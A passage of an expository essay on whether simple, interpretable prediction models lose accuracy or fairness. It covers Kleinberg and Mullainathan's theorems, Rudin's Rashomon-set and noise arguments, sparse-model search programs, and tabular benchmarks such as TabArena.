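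Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same pattern in an example of their own. They call the intuition that simpler rules are fairer misleading, because a different rule beats the simple one on both accuracy and equity. That is a good answer for a college that wants a more equal class, but a weak one for a regulator deciding whether to lift a legibility mandate, because the theorem guarantees only that a better rule exists, not that anyone will choose it. If the mandate were lifted, a lender that cares only about repayment would rank by f, and in this example group D would lose a third of its places.

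The result also depends on how one measures fairness. *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Agarwal, 2021), a workshop paper, uses the same cells but measures fairness by a rule's mistakes instead of by group D's share of places. It gives the most weight to rejecting good D applicants and accepting bad A applicants, and less or no weight to the opposite mistakes. A perfectly accurate rule is therefore perfectly fair by this measure, but not necessarily by group D's share.

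Suppose that only the heavier mistakes count, and that f is each applicant's chance of succeeding. The grades-only rule makes 40 of these mistakes on average, by refusing 32 D applicants who would have succeeded and admitting 8 A applicants who will fail. Ranking by true f reduces the average to 37.5, and admitting the ten D applicants first reduces it to about 35. Just reading the essays therefore makes the college fairer by Agarwal's measure but less equitable by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, warns against assuming that a trade-off between formal quantities is a conflict between the values they stand for, and in this example even the two formal measures of fairness change in opposite directions.

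### The better rule uses group membership

Both improved rules in the example treat applicants with identical records differently because of their group. One guarantees a place to a D applicant with high grades and a strong essay but admits an A applicant with the same record only by lottery. The other penalizes weak essays only for A applicants. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) point out in *Algorithm Design* that American law forbids lenders to do this on the basis of race or gender.

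Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that their groups need not be legally protected. Group D could be applicants from poor districts or weak schools, whom many colleges already favour. They add that judging what is lost under a prohibition requires first working out what decision-makers could do without it. These are reasonable defences of the mathematics, but a bank that may not use race still cannot adopt the improved rule.

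The college in the example also cannot get the same gains without considering applicants' group. With 100 places, it can match the grades-only average of 0.75 only by admitting the 100 applicants with high grades, so any rule that improves on grades alone must rank them ahead of everyone else. Among these applicants, group D makes up 20 percent of those with strong essays and 40 percent of those with weak essays. Favouring strong essays therefore raises the average but lowers group D's share, and favouring weak essays does the reverse.

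There is a small exception if the college knows it will always have exactly 50 places. It could then randomly admit 34 applicants with high grades and strong essays and 16 with low grades and strong essays. That gives an average of 0.77, with 31 percent from group D. But the college would be turning away 16 of the best applicants to admit 16 much weaker ones, which few admissions officers would want to defend.

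Agarwal generalized the improvement theorem by dropping the disadvantage condition. For any simple rule that ignores group, Agarwal proves that some other rule improves accuracy, the error-based measure and group D's share together. But without that condition the groups are interchangeable in the proof, so the argument about shares applies equally to group A. For example, if the college first admits the 40 A applicants with high grades and strong essays and then fills the remaining places by grades, the average rises to 0.85 and group D's share drops to 10 percent. A decision-maker who has more features and may use group can thus raise accuracy while shifting places towards whichever group it prefers, which a simple rule that ignores group prevents.

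### When a feature measures one group better

The model also assumes that f does not depend on group once the features are known. If it does, for example because of an unrecorded hardship, there is an incentive to use group even in the most complex model, so simplification did not create that incentive. The assumption is doubtful when a feature is a better measure for one group than for the other. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that past health-care costs predict medical need better for white patients than for Black patients, and that SAT scores predict college grades better for students from richer families.

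Dropping a feature can make a rule fairer if fairness means a small gap between the groups' error rates. Liang and colleagues give an example in which half of each group is qualified. A test identifies the qualified members of one group perfectly but is right only 60 percent of the time for the other. Without the test, the decision-maker errs half the time in both groups. Using it lowers the error rate to zero for the first group and 40 percent for the second, which creates a gap. A regulator who cared only about the gap would ban the test, even though the ban would increase errors in both groups.

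The published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), shows that giving up accuracy for both groups to narrow the gap between them is justified only if the inputs are "group skewed", meaning that one group has fewer errors even under the rule that is best for the other. Without such skew, banning an informative input is always a mistake, even for a regulator who can control only what the decision-maker sees. This result supports Kleinberg and Mullainathan's suspicion of discarding information in a more general setting, though it uses a different measure of fairness.

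Some institutions have deliberately simplified information to influence who gets in. Liang and colleagues recount that in 1997, administrators at Berkeley reported applicants' law-school test scores to the admissions committee only as ranges, as part of an effort to change the school's admissions policy. A ban on considering group membership can make this more attractive. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers as saying that, since the ban on affirmative action, universities with certain preferences have more reason to drop test scores.

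The limited experimental evidence is also mixed. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a study that varied how many features a model could use. The effect on fairness depended mainly on how strongly group membership, the other features and the outcome were correlated. The survey concludes that the trade-off is complex and depends on the data.

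### Disadvantage at every level

The disadvantage condition is stricter than it may look, because the ratio of A to D has to rise at every step up in f. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average for group D is not enough. Scaled up to 1,000 applicants, their counterexample looks like this:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | f | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 40 | 60 |
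| Yes | No | 0.60 | 60 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 | 60 | 70 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 340 | 350 |

Group A has the higher overall average, 0.182 to group D's 0.174. But among people with the first feature, group D averages 0.825 and group A 0.72, and group D is also slightly ahead among people without it. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups reverses when each group is divided by a third factor. If a decision-maker ignores the second feature and starts using group membership, she will now favour group D. The improvement theorem also fails, because no rule strictly improves on the one that uses the first feature and group membership.

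So a bank can't conclude that the theorems apply to its customers just because one group has lower average repayment. It would have to check the whole distribution. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open how far one could weaken the condition.

### Scorecards, additive models and limited data

In the theorems, a "simple" rule divides people into cells that each fix a few features. A points scorecard does not appear to fit this definition, because applicants can reach the same total with different combinations of features. The broader version of the improvement theorem still applies to scorecards, because it covers any rule that ignores group and gives the same score to people with different values of f, provided that the scores rank in the order of the actual averages. The five-line FICO scorecard, for example, has only about a dozen possible totals for more than 10,000 applicants, so many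 applicants share a score.

An additive model with 23 curves may produce hardly any ties, but it can still rank people wrongly because it represents f as a sum. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say it is an open question whether a similar result holds for weighted sums, and Agarwal's extension does not cover them either. The theorems are therefore evidence against replacing a complex model with a rule of a few lines, but they provide little evidence about replacing it with a large model whose parts a person can read.

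Another gap is that the theorems compare rules whose scores are exact averages of the true f, while a real lender has to estimate those averages from past cases. The theorems do allow for chance in the outcomes, since f can be a probability, as it was in the college example. But if the college had records of ten earlier D applicants with high grades and strong essays, the success rate it observed would typically miss the true 0.9 by almost 0.1. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations for each group, and a lender with 10,000 files will have no cases for most of them.

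Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that developers often choose simpler models because complex ones can fit old data better and new data worse. They treat lost equity as a further drawback of that choice. But a better rule is of little use if nobody can find it in the available data. Even with perfect knowledge, the loss may be tiny, because the share of applicants moved in the proof can be arbitrarily small. The size of the loss on real, noisy records is a separate question, and Rudin argues from this noise that there are simple models nearly as good as the best.

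## The argument that many good models include a simple one

Rudin's argument starts from a paper that reached the opposite conclusion about simplicity, Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), on how statisticians should learn from data. Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. He also believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", he wrote. Breiman had co-invented CART, the standard 1984 method for growing decision trees, and later invented random forests, which combine many trees. He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction.

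Rudin replies that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one, so accuracy need not conflict with simplicity. She made this argument in her paper against explaining black boxes and restated it in 2025 as a direct answer to Breiman. She thinks he saw a conflict because the simple models he knew were linear regressions and CART trees. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of re-arrest by the same amount for every year of age. The real risk falls with age and then levels off, and an additive model can follow that curve.

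Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), made a version of this reply in his comment on Breiman's paper. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. His "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm. Hoadley's models support her argument about readable models but not about simple rules, because they use around 30 inputs.

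Even if there are many good models, all of them could be complicated, so the argument also needs a link between complicated models and simple ones.

### Counting the simple models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, supply that connection with a theorem. They define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 280 of 1,000 records wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F with at most 290 mistakes.

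The Rashomon set depends on the choice of F. A tree in the Rashomon set of small trees performs nearly as well as the best small tree, but the best small tree may perform much worse than the best model of any kind. The theorem therefore uses two classes, a complex one and a simple one contained in it, and counts the simple models that perform nearly as well as the best complex model.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that every model in the complex class's Rashomon set has a simple model within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ. The second is that the loss changes gradually, so that two models at distance d differ in loss by at most K × d for some fixed K.

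The proof then starts with the largest possible collection of models from the Rashomon set that are all more than 2δ apart. The number of models in this collection is the packing number. Balls of radius δ around these models don't overlap. By the closeness assumption, each ball contains a simple model, and these simple models are all different because no two balls overlap. There are therefore at least as many simple models as balls. A larger Rashomon set generally has room for more balls.

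Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose risk estimate is below a cut-off, and all cut-offs from 66 to 82 are about equally accurate. The complex class allows any cut-off, while the simple class allows only multiples of five. Every number is within 2.5 of a multiple of five, so δ is 2.5. The lender can find four good cut-offs more than 5 apart, such as 66, 71.2, 76.4 and 81.6. The nearest multiples of five are 65, 70, 75 and 80, which gives four simple rules.

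One of the four, 65, is just outside the range of good cut-offs, which reveals a small gap in the proof. According to the theorem, all the simple models are in the Rashomon set, but the proof only shows that each is within δ of a member, so a simple model's loss can exceed the tolerance by up to K × δ. Counting only balls that lie entirely inside the set, as Rudin and colleagues do in their later summary, closes the gap. In the example, that leaves three balls and three simple rules: 70, 75 and 80.

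The size of the balls determines how simple the guaranteed models are. Rudin illustrates this with polynomials. A ball around a high-degree polynomial includes smoother functions, and if the ball is large enough, some of those have a lower degree. For example, between −1 and 1, the cubic 1.25x³ − 0.3125x is never more than 0.0625 away from x⁵, but even the best straight line is about 0.33 away at some points. A ball of radius 0.1 around x⁵ therefore contains a cubic but no straight line. Similarly, a Rashomon set could be large enough to guarantee an additive model but too small to guarantee a five-line scorecard.

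### What the closeness assumption does

Most of the conclusion comes from the closeness assumption. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and that neighbour's loss is at most K × δ higher. This holds even if there is only one good model. A large Rashomon set increases the number of good simple models, which gives a developer more choice, but it doesn't make simple models close to complex ones.

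Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption as reasonable. They argue that shallow trees approximate deeper trees and that any ensemble of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But that single tree may be enormous. It could need as many as 300 questions on one path to reproduce 100 trees that are each three questions deep. Whether a tree five questions deep comes close enough depends on the data. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

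They also prove a version that assumes the simple models are drawn at random from the complex ones, instead of assuming closeness. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good, a random draw of 526 will almost certainly include a good one. They call this example artificial. On real datasets, they measured the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models in a class that are good, and even the ratios they describe as large were around 10⁻³⁷ percent. At that ratio, a random draw would need more than 10³⁹ models to be reasonably sure of including a good one. If small scorecards and trees do well on such data, it must be because they are spread usefully among the complex models, which is again the closeness assumption.

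### Why noisy outcomes favour simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise is the reason there are so often many good models. Noise here means that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers with identical records may repay differently because one later loses her job.

Their account starts with the variance of the loss. They model noise by flipping each recorded outcome with probability ρ. If a model is wrong about 10 percent of the clean outcomes and ρ is 20 percent, its error rate on the noisy outcomes is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26 percent. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the variance of the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19. On a test of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the measured error rate rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

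Higher variance makes training results a worse guide to new cases. With probability at least 1 − α, every model that is truly close to the best satisfies

true loss − training loss ≤ (2/3n) log(N/α) + √( (2σ²/n) log(N/α) )

where n is the number of records, N is the number of such models and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 records, a million good models and α at 5 percent, the permitted gap is about 7 points when σ² is 0.09 and about 9 points when it is 0.19.

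An analyst who checks her models on held-out data will notice the gap and move to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets by adding noise and using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, to choose the depth of a CART tree. As they added more noise, the chosen trees became shallower and boosted ensembles ended up with fewer trees.

A larger share of the models in the simpler class is near-optimal. Each extra level of a decision tree adds far more bad trees than good ones, so the share of good trees falls as the class grows. The 2023 paper proves this for fully grown trees under conditions on their leaves and inputs, and reports the same pattern for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets. The analyst can then apply the packing argument again to look for an even simpler model.

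This explains why a sensible analyst ends up with a less complex model than she first tried, but it doesn't show that the model is a simple rule. Someone who cuts a boosted ensemble from 500 trees to 100 because of overfitting has done what the theory predicts and still has a black box. The smaller class may also contain fewer good models, even if they make up a larger share of it. In the last step, "good" is relative to the best model in that smaller class.

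There is also less pressure to simplify when there is more data. With a million records instead of 1,000, the bound above shrinks to about a quarter of a point even at the higher variance, so a national lender can fit a complex model without much overfitting. Noise also narrows the difference between models' error rates, regardless of the number of records. If one model gets 10 percent of clean outcomes wrong and another gets 14 percent wrong, flipping a fifth of the outcomes raises their error rates to 26 and 28.4 percent. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a tolerance of 3 points now puts the weaker model in the Rashomon set.

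The 2023 paper tests for this growth directly. The researchers flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in each of 12 datasets, repeated each noise level 25 times and counted every sparse tree of depth four within the tolerance. On average, the count rose with noise. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to many good models is mainly experimental and that they lack tight theoretical bounds.

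### Where the theory does not apply

Rudin excludes vision and language from her claim because she regards them as free of noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains one, so the label involves no chance. She says the complex neural networks that dominate these fields have made no comparable difference on noisy problems. When a complicated function determines the labels exactly, the Rashomon set can be very small, and the theory then gives no reason to expect it to include a simple model.

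Rudin and colleagues give clear differences between classes as a cause of large Rashomon sets, separate from noise. Images of handwritten digits have almost no noise, yet nearly any method classifies them well because the digits look so different from one another.

A problem can also become less noisy when the developer gets better inputs. Defaults may look largely random given 23 facts from a credit bureau, but less random given two years of the borrower's bank transactions. A regulator therefore can't conclude from the theory that a simple model will remain competitive once lenders have the richer data. Rudin's distinction applies to an outcome and a particular set of inputs, so a rule written for "credit scoring" as a whole would cover problems with very different amounts of noise.

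### A test before the search

Before searching for a simple model, a developer can get a hint about whether one exists. Semenova and colleagues ran five common algorithms on 38 public datasets: logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. They estimated the size of each Rashomon set by sampling 250,000 decision trees of depth seven for each split of the data, with a tolerance of 5 points. Wherever the set was large, all five algorithms had training accuracy within about 5 points of each other, and all did about as well on new data as on the training data. They recommend that developers infer the reverse, that if very different algorithms perform similarly, the Rashomon set may be large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile.

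That inference is less certain than the result behind it. Some datasets had similar scores across algorithms but a small measured Rashomon set, possibly because correlated inputs distorted the measurement. The algorithms might also have found nearly the same model, so the developer should check whether their predictions differ on individual cases. On the FICO loan records, the models seem to work differently. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the outside risk estimate raised the loss of boosted trees by 18 percent and that of logistic regression by 2 percent. Logistic regression relied more on the share of available credit the applicant was using, and scrambling that input raised its loss by 23 percent.

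A 5-point band is also wide for this debate, since the disputed loss is often only a point or two. The comparison already includes two fairly simple methods. If logistic regression does as well as a random forest, the developer has a readable model and doesn't need a theorem to show that one exists. The test is most useful for deciding whether to try for something smaller, such as a scorecard.

Semenova and colleagues suggest choosing the size by comparing trees of one to seven levels. Extra levels typically reduce the training error at first, but later mostly add bad trees to the class. The researchers recommend stopping at the turning point. All 38 datasets followed at least part of this pattern.

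### Finding a simple model that is also accurate

CART grows a tree one question at a time, picking the one that best separates the cases at that point and never changing it later. Suppose that borrowers default if they have either a new job or a new mortgage but not both, and that all four combinations are equally common. Asking about the job or the mortgage alone doesn't separate the defaulters, so CART's criterion doesn't favor starting with either question, although the two together predict every default.

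Newer programs search over whole trees or rule lists. They look for the model that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size can be the number of rules or end points. If λ is 0.01, the program adds another rule only if it cuts errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible model would take far too long, so the programs use mathematical bounds to discard whole families at once. One of them, CORELS, needed less than a minute to find the best rule list for re-arrest records from Florida. The list has three rules about age, sex and past offences. On the FICO records, a related program called GOSDT took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points.

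Scorecards are hard to build because the points have to be whole numbers. If each of 23 inputs can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are more than 10³⁰ possible cards. Developers often fit an ordinary regression and round the results, which Rudin says tends to produce inaccurate cards. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a scorecard by adding and removing inputs and rounding. He was later helped by RiskSLIM, a program that searches the whole-number cards directly and penalises each input used. It can find the best card, or one close to it, within minutes for a moderate number of inputs and any number of records.

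Another program, TreeFARMS, returns every sparse tree within the tolerance. Rudin and colleagues display the 1,365 best trees for the Florida records so that a user can browse them for one that fits what she knows about the subject. If a lender sets the tolerance relative to its black box's error, the same kind of search can determine whether any small tree comes within, say, one point of the black box on the lender's records. The search gives stronger evidence than the theorem because it doesn't depend on the closeness assumption.

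These programs answer much, but not all, of the objection that a simple model may exist without anyone being able to find it. The underlying problems are computationally hard in the worst case, and a lender with 500 inputs may have to discard most of them for the search to finish. Rudin concedes that accurate interpretable models may be hard to find and that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them. She argues that in high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs the extra work.

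A developer who has to comply with a legibility mandate may not do that work. Rudin and colleagues report that most courses teach no interpretable method newer than CART and C4.5, a similar program from the 1990s, and that CART rarely produces a tree in the Rashomon set, even when researchers rerun it many times on different parts of the data. Forecasts of the loss under a mandate therefore depend on which program the forecaster expects developers to use. The theory describes the smallest loss a skilled developer could achieve, and someone using the default tree in a standard toolkit would probably lose more.

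The mandates Rudin proposes deal with part of this problem. One would ban a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only if an interpretable model performs equally well, so it is designed not to reduce accuracy. A weaker one would require a firm that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. How well either mandate works depends on who searches for the interpretable model, because a firm that wants to keep its black box has a reason to search badly and report that nothing simple came close. Rudin expects fear of criticism to discourage this, but outside researchers would need access to the firm's data to expose a poor search.

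### Why both theories can be true

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some more complex rule always beats a simple one, while Rudin and her colleagues argue that simple models are often as good as any. The two claims are compatible because they use different standards of comparison. Suppose a simple rule is half a percentage point less accurate than the best possible rule. If the tolerance is one point, the simple rule belongs to the Rashomon set, and Rudin would call it as good as the best for practical purposes. It is also strictly worse than another rule, as the improvement theorem requires.

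A developer with 1,000 noisy test cases could easily miss that half-point difference in accuracy. Over 100,000 decisions, it adds up to 500 extra mistakes, and average accuracy doesn't show whether they fall mostly on one group.

Rudin and colleagues attribute the difference to what the simple model has to match. They cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan for the point that replacing a fixed, complicated function with a simpler one usually loses something, but say that fitting a simple model to noisy outcomes need not involve a trade-off. Their argument is persuasive when data are limited, because a complex model would partly be fitting the noise. But noise hides the true probabilities of repayment without making the function behind them any simpler. As a lender collects more records, it can estimate those probabilities more precisely, and a disadvantage too small to detect in 10,000 files may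 be easy to measure in ten million.

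## Benchmarks of simple and complex models on tables of data

A benchmark trains several kinds of model on the same records and scores each one on records it has not seen. It can therefore measure the size of the loss, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof does not establish. The results depend mostly on how small the interpretable model must be and which black box it is compared with. Rules that a person can work by hand usually score worse than black boxes, and on a few problems they score much worse. Large additive models do about as well as boosted trees on most yes-or-no outcomes, but boosted trees are no longer the best black boxes.

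### Rules with at most seven parts

A 2022 study compared very small models with black boxes on 90 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Each small model could have at most seven elements, a common estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. That meant up to seven end points in a decision tree, seven rules in a rule list, or seven weights in a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. The black boxes were random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer. Trees, rule lists and regressions also counted as black boxes if they had more than 50 elements.

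The best black box beat the best simple model on 69 percent of the datasets. On most datasets the gap was small, but on a few it was very large, and on a few others the simple model did much better. An average over all 90 datasets would hide this variation, so a supervisor who knew only that simple rules scored about a point lower on average could badly misjudge a particular problem. The researchers' initial analysis suggested that the gap depends on how complicated and noisy the data are, which fits Rudin's argument that noise favours simple models.

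The 69 percent is a rough figure. The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test records, which favors the kind with more candidates, in this case the black boxes. They left out boosted trees, which would probably have improved the black boxes' results, and newer programs such as GOSDT that search for the best small tree, which would probably have improved the simple models' results. Some of the datasets were also artificial.

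They found that small models could easily be made slightly more accurate, on average, by training them on the black box's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes. This may have worked because the black box had already filtered out some of the noise. A lender that did this could then discard the black box and make decisions with the small model. Its explanations would be exact, whereas a lender that kept the black box and used the small model only to explain it would give inexact explanations.

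In the FICO contest, the best-known case of a tie, the additive model by Chen and colleagues did as well as boosted trees, while small trees and short rules were about two points behind. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) later tested 16 methods on home-equity credit records that appear to be FICO's. The EBM, an additive model, and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, both reached an AUC of 0.799. Logistic regression reached 0.786 and the best method 0.801.

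These records may suit simple models unusually well because one of the 23 inputs, the outside risk estimate, already condenses much of a borrower's history into a single number. Two of the five lines on the FICO scorecard use it. A lender starting from raw bank transactions would have no such input unless another model produced it.

### Additive models against boosted trees

Most recent benchmarks test bigger interpretable models, especially the EBM. Kruschel and colleagues compared modern additive models, and Billa and colleagues describe their study as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The EBM and IGANN, an additive model that uses small neural networks to draw its curves, both did well. No other model in the study was better than these two on accuracy and interpretability together.

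Billa and colleagues compared interpretable models only with each other, so their results can't show what a developer loses by giving up a black box. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets where the outcome is a quantity, such as a price, and seven on 79 datasets where it is yes or no. Some methods, including the EBM, were in both groups. On the datasets with quantities as outcomes, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, consistently outperformed the others. They could also predict fairly well from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best.

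For yes-or-no outcomes, the interpretable methods in the benchmark, which ranged from small optimised trees to the EBM, had no stable ranking. Their performance overlapped heavily, and a dataset's characteristics did not usefully indicate which would do best. Most decisions about loans, bail and hiring have yes-or-no outcomes, so a supervisor has no good basis for telling lenders which interpretable model to use, and a developer has to try several. This can be slow, because methods that search for very small models took much longer to train.

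Neither study compares the size of the interpretable model with that of the black box it might replace. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) makes this comparison on 40 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, of which 24 are real and 16 are artificial, built to contain particular interactions between inputs. The study compares the EBM and two boosted-tree programs with three smaller models. One is RuleFit, which extracts rules from a collection of trees and keeps the useful ones. Krishnamoorthy designed the other two, both called IAIML, to find pairs of inputs that are informative only in combination.

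These are the averages for the 24 real datasets:

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.909 | 87.9% | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 87.4% | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.908 | 87.4% | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 86.6% | 133 |
| IAIML, relaxed screening | 0.900 | 86.8% | 140 |
| IAIML, added pair terms | 0.898 | 86.7% | 134 |

The EBM ties with the boosted trees, and the compact models score 0.8 to 1.1 AUC points lower. Over all 40 datasets, the EBM is slightly ahead with an AUC of 0.919, but it has 3,273 components on average, almost twice as many as XGBoost. The two IAIML models have about 120 components each and score 0.6 to 1.4 points lower than the EBM and boosted trees.

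What counts as a component depends on the model. For boosted trees, it is an end point of a tree. For RuleFit and IAIML, it is a rule, a pattern or a weighted input. An EBM stores its curves as tables of values, and each cell counts as one component. A curve with 30 steps has 30 cells, but a term for a pair of inputs with 30 steps each has 900. People read a curve as a picture, so 3,273 cells are much easier to take in than 3,273 separate facts. For RuleFit, the count understates the work of reading the model, since a typical rule combines three or four conditions.

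The interpretable model that performs as well as boosted trees is often not a simple rule. People can read its curves one at a time but could not compute a score from them by hand. The compact models are not simple rules either, because adding up 130 terms takes a computer. The study doesn't include any scorecards or trees with seven end points, and models that simple would probably lose more than the 0.8 to 1.1 points in the table. A law that requires readable parts may therefore reduce performance very little compared with boosted trees, while a law that requires a rule short enough for an index card could reduce it a lot.

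### Foundation models and the TabArena leaderboard

For many years boosted trees were the standard choice for tables, so most benchmarks used them to represent black-box models. Tabular foundation models have now overtaken them. These are large neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. The user supplies past records with known outcomes along with the new cases, and the model predicts the new outcomes without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with 220 million parameters that accepts up to a million records. Nobody can read such a model the way a loan officer reads a curve, though a lender could apply a post-hoc method to it.

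TabArena is the main public leaderboard for such comparisons. Erickson and colleagues checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They tried up to 200 random settings of each method and ranked the methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. Every dataset is a match between each pair of methods, and the method with the lower error wins. The ratings then predict how often one method will beat another:

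chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The scale has no natural zero, so the organisers set the score of a random forest with default settings to 1,000.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the full leaderboard as of October 2026. It has 99 entries because many methods appear once with default settings, once with tuned settings and once as a blend of several tuned versions. The EBM's best entry, a blend, ranks 58th.

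| Entry | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, blended | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost, blended | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM, blended | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression, blended | 988 | 33.8% |

According to the formula, LightGBM should beat the EBM on 71 percent of datasets and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on 98 percent. The foundation models' ratings are for default settings.

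Elo counts wins and ignores their size. Suppose one method has an AUC of 0.801 on every dataset and another has 0.799. The first wins every match and gets an enormous lead in Elo, although it ranks only two more pairs correctly in every thousand. So Kumo-Tabular's 700-point lead over the EBM could in principle come from tiny differences.

The last column shows that the differences are not all tiny. TabArena calls this measure improvability. On each dataset it is

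(this method's error − the best method's error) / this method's error

and the leaderboard averages it over all 51. To see roughly what the averages imply, imagine a dataset on which every method has exactly its average shortfall. If the EBM's error is 100, LightGBM's is about 96 and Kumo-Tabular's about 83. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. A lender whose EBM has an AUC of 0.80 would get about 0.81 from LightGBM and 0.83 from Kumo-Tabular.

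The EBM trails boosted trees most when the outcome is a quantity. On the 13 such datasets, it is 365 Elo points behind LightGBM, which means it loses about nine times in ten. For a dataset on the noise an aircraft wing section makes, Erickson and colleagues report a typical error of 1.94 for the EBM, 1.45 for LightGBM and 1.07 for TabPFNv2, an early foundation model. The noise probably depends on several inputs acting together, which an additive model with a few pairwise terms can't represent. On the 38 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes or several categories, the EBM is only 114 points behind and should win about one match in three. This is close to Krishnamoorthy's result on real data, where LightGBM was ahead by about 0.1 AUC points.

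Black boxes are also improving faster than interpretable models. In mid-2025, the best method's error was on average 14.4 percent lower than the EBM's and 8.3 percent lower than LightGBM's. By October 2026, these gaps had grown to 20.6 and 17.1 percent. Part of the increase may be luck, since the best of 99 entries benefits more from chance than the best of a shorter list. But most of it probably reflects real progress, because the same few foundation models lead on many datasets.

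Several people who built TabArena, including Erickson and Purucker, also worked on TabPFN-3.5, so they have an interest in the ranking. However, the top entries in the October table come from other developers.

This progress affects Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. In 2024, a developer could have satisfied most people by comparing an EBM with XGBoost. If the comparison must now include Kumo-Tabular, the interpretable model will fall short more often and the ban will apply to fewer problems.

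### Loan records and other noisy data

The foundation models' lead may be much smaller on the noisy problems where Rudin thinks simple models do best. Erickson and colleagues give results for each dataset, and the table lists AUCs from mid-2025 for six that show how much the gaps vary. The first three columns are for blended versions, and the last is for the best single method in any version.

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best method |
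|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on credit cards | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.837 | 0.844 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Use of a coupon offered to a driver | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.845 | 0.852 |
| Airline customers' satisfaction | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

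Switching from the EBM to the best method would reduce the error by 1 percent on home-equity credit and by 64 percent on airline satisfaction, so the average reduction of 20 percent is a poor forecast for either. Percentage reductions are also easy to misread. The 64 percent amounts to less than one AUC point, because the EBM already reaches 0.986 on airline satisfaction.

On credit-card default, the EBM beats logistic regression by almost four points, and the best method beats the EBM by less than half a point. Most of the benefit comes from replacing straight lines with curves, which supports Rudin's reply to Breiman. The bankruptcy results are a reason not to generalise this to all of finance. The EBM beats LightGBM there, but TabPFNv2 has about half the EBM's error.

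These results are from mid-2025. The October 2026 leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether Kumo-Tabular does better on loan records. If very different methods all score between 0.799 and 0.801, those 23 inputs probably contain little more predictive information, but a stronger method could still prove that wrong.

Cheng and colleagues warn that their own foundation model may do worse on noisy data, though they have not measured whether it does. They train it on artificial tables and throw out those whose outcomes are too hard to predict from the inputs, but many real datasets look like the tables they throw out.

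An experiment in *TabICLv2* (2026) suggests the opposite. Cheng and colleagues built their model on this earlier foundation model, which was also trained with unpredictable tables removed. The experiment replaced up to half of the training labels in six low-noise datasets with random ones, and the model's performance tended to fall less than that of tree-based methods. But random labels only obscure a strong pattern, which can still be found. The pattern in loan records may itself be weak, and resistance to bad labels would then help much less.

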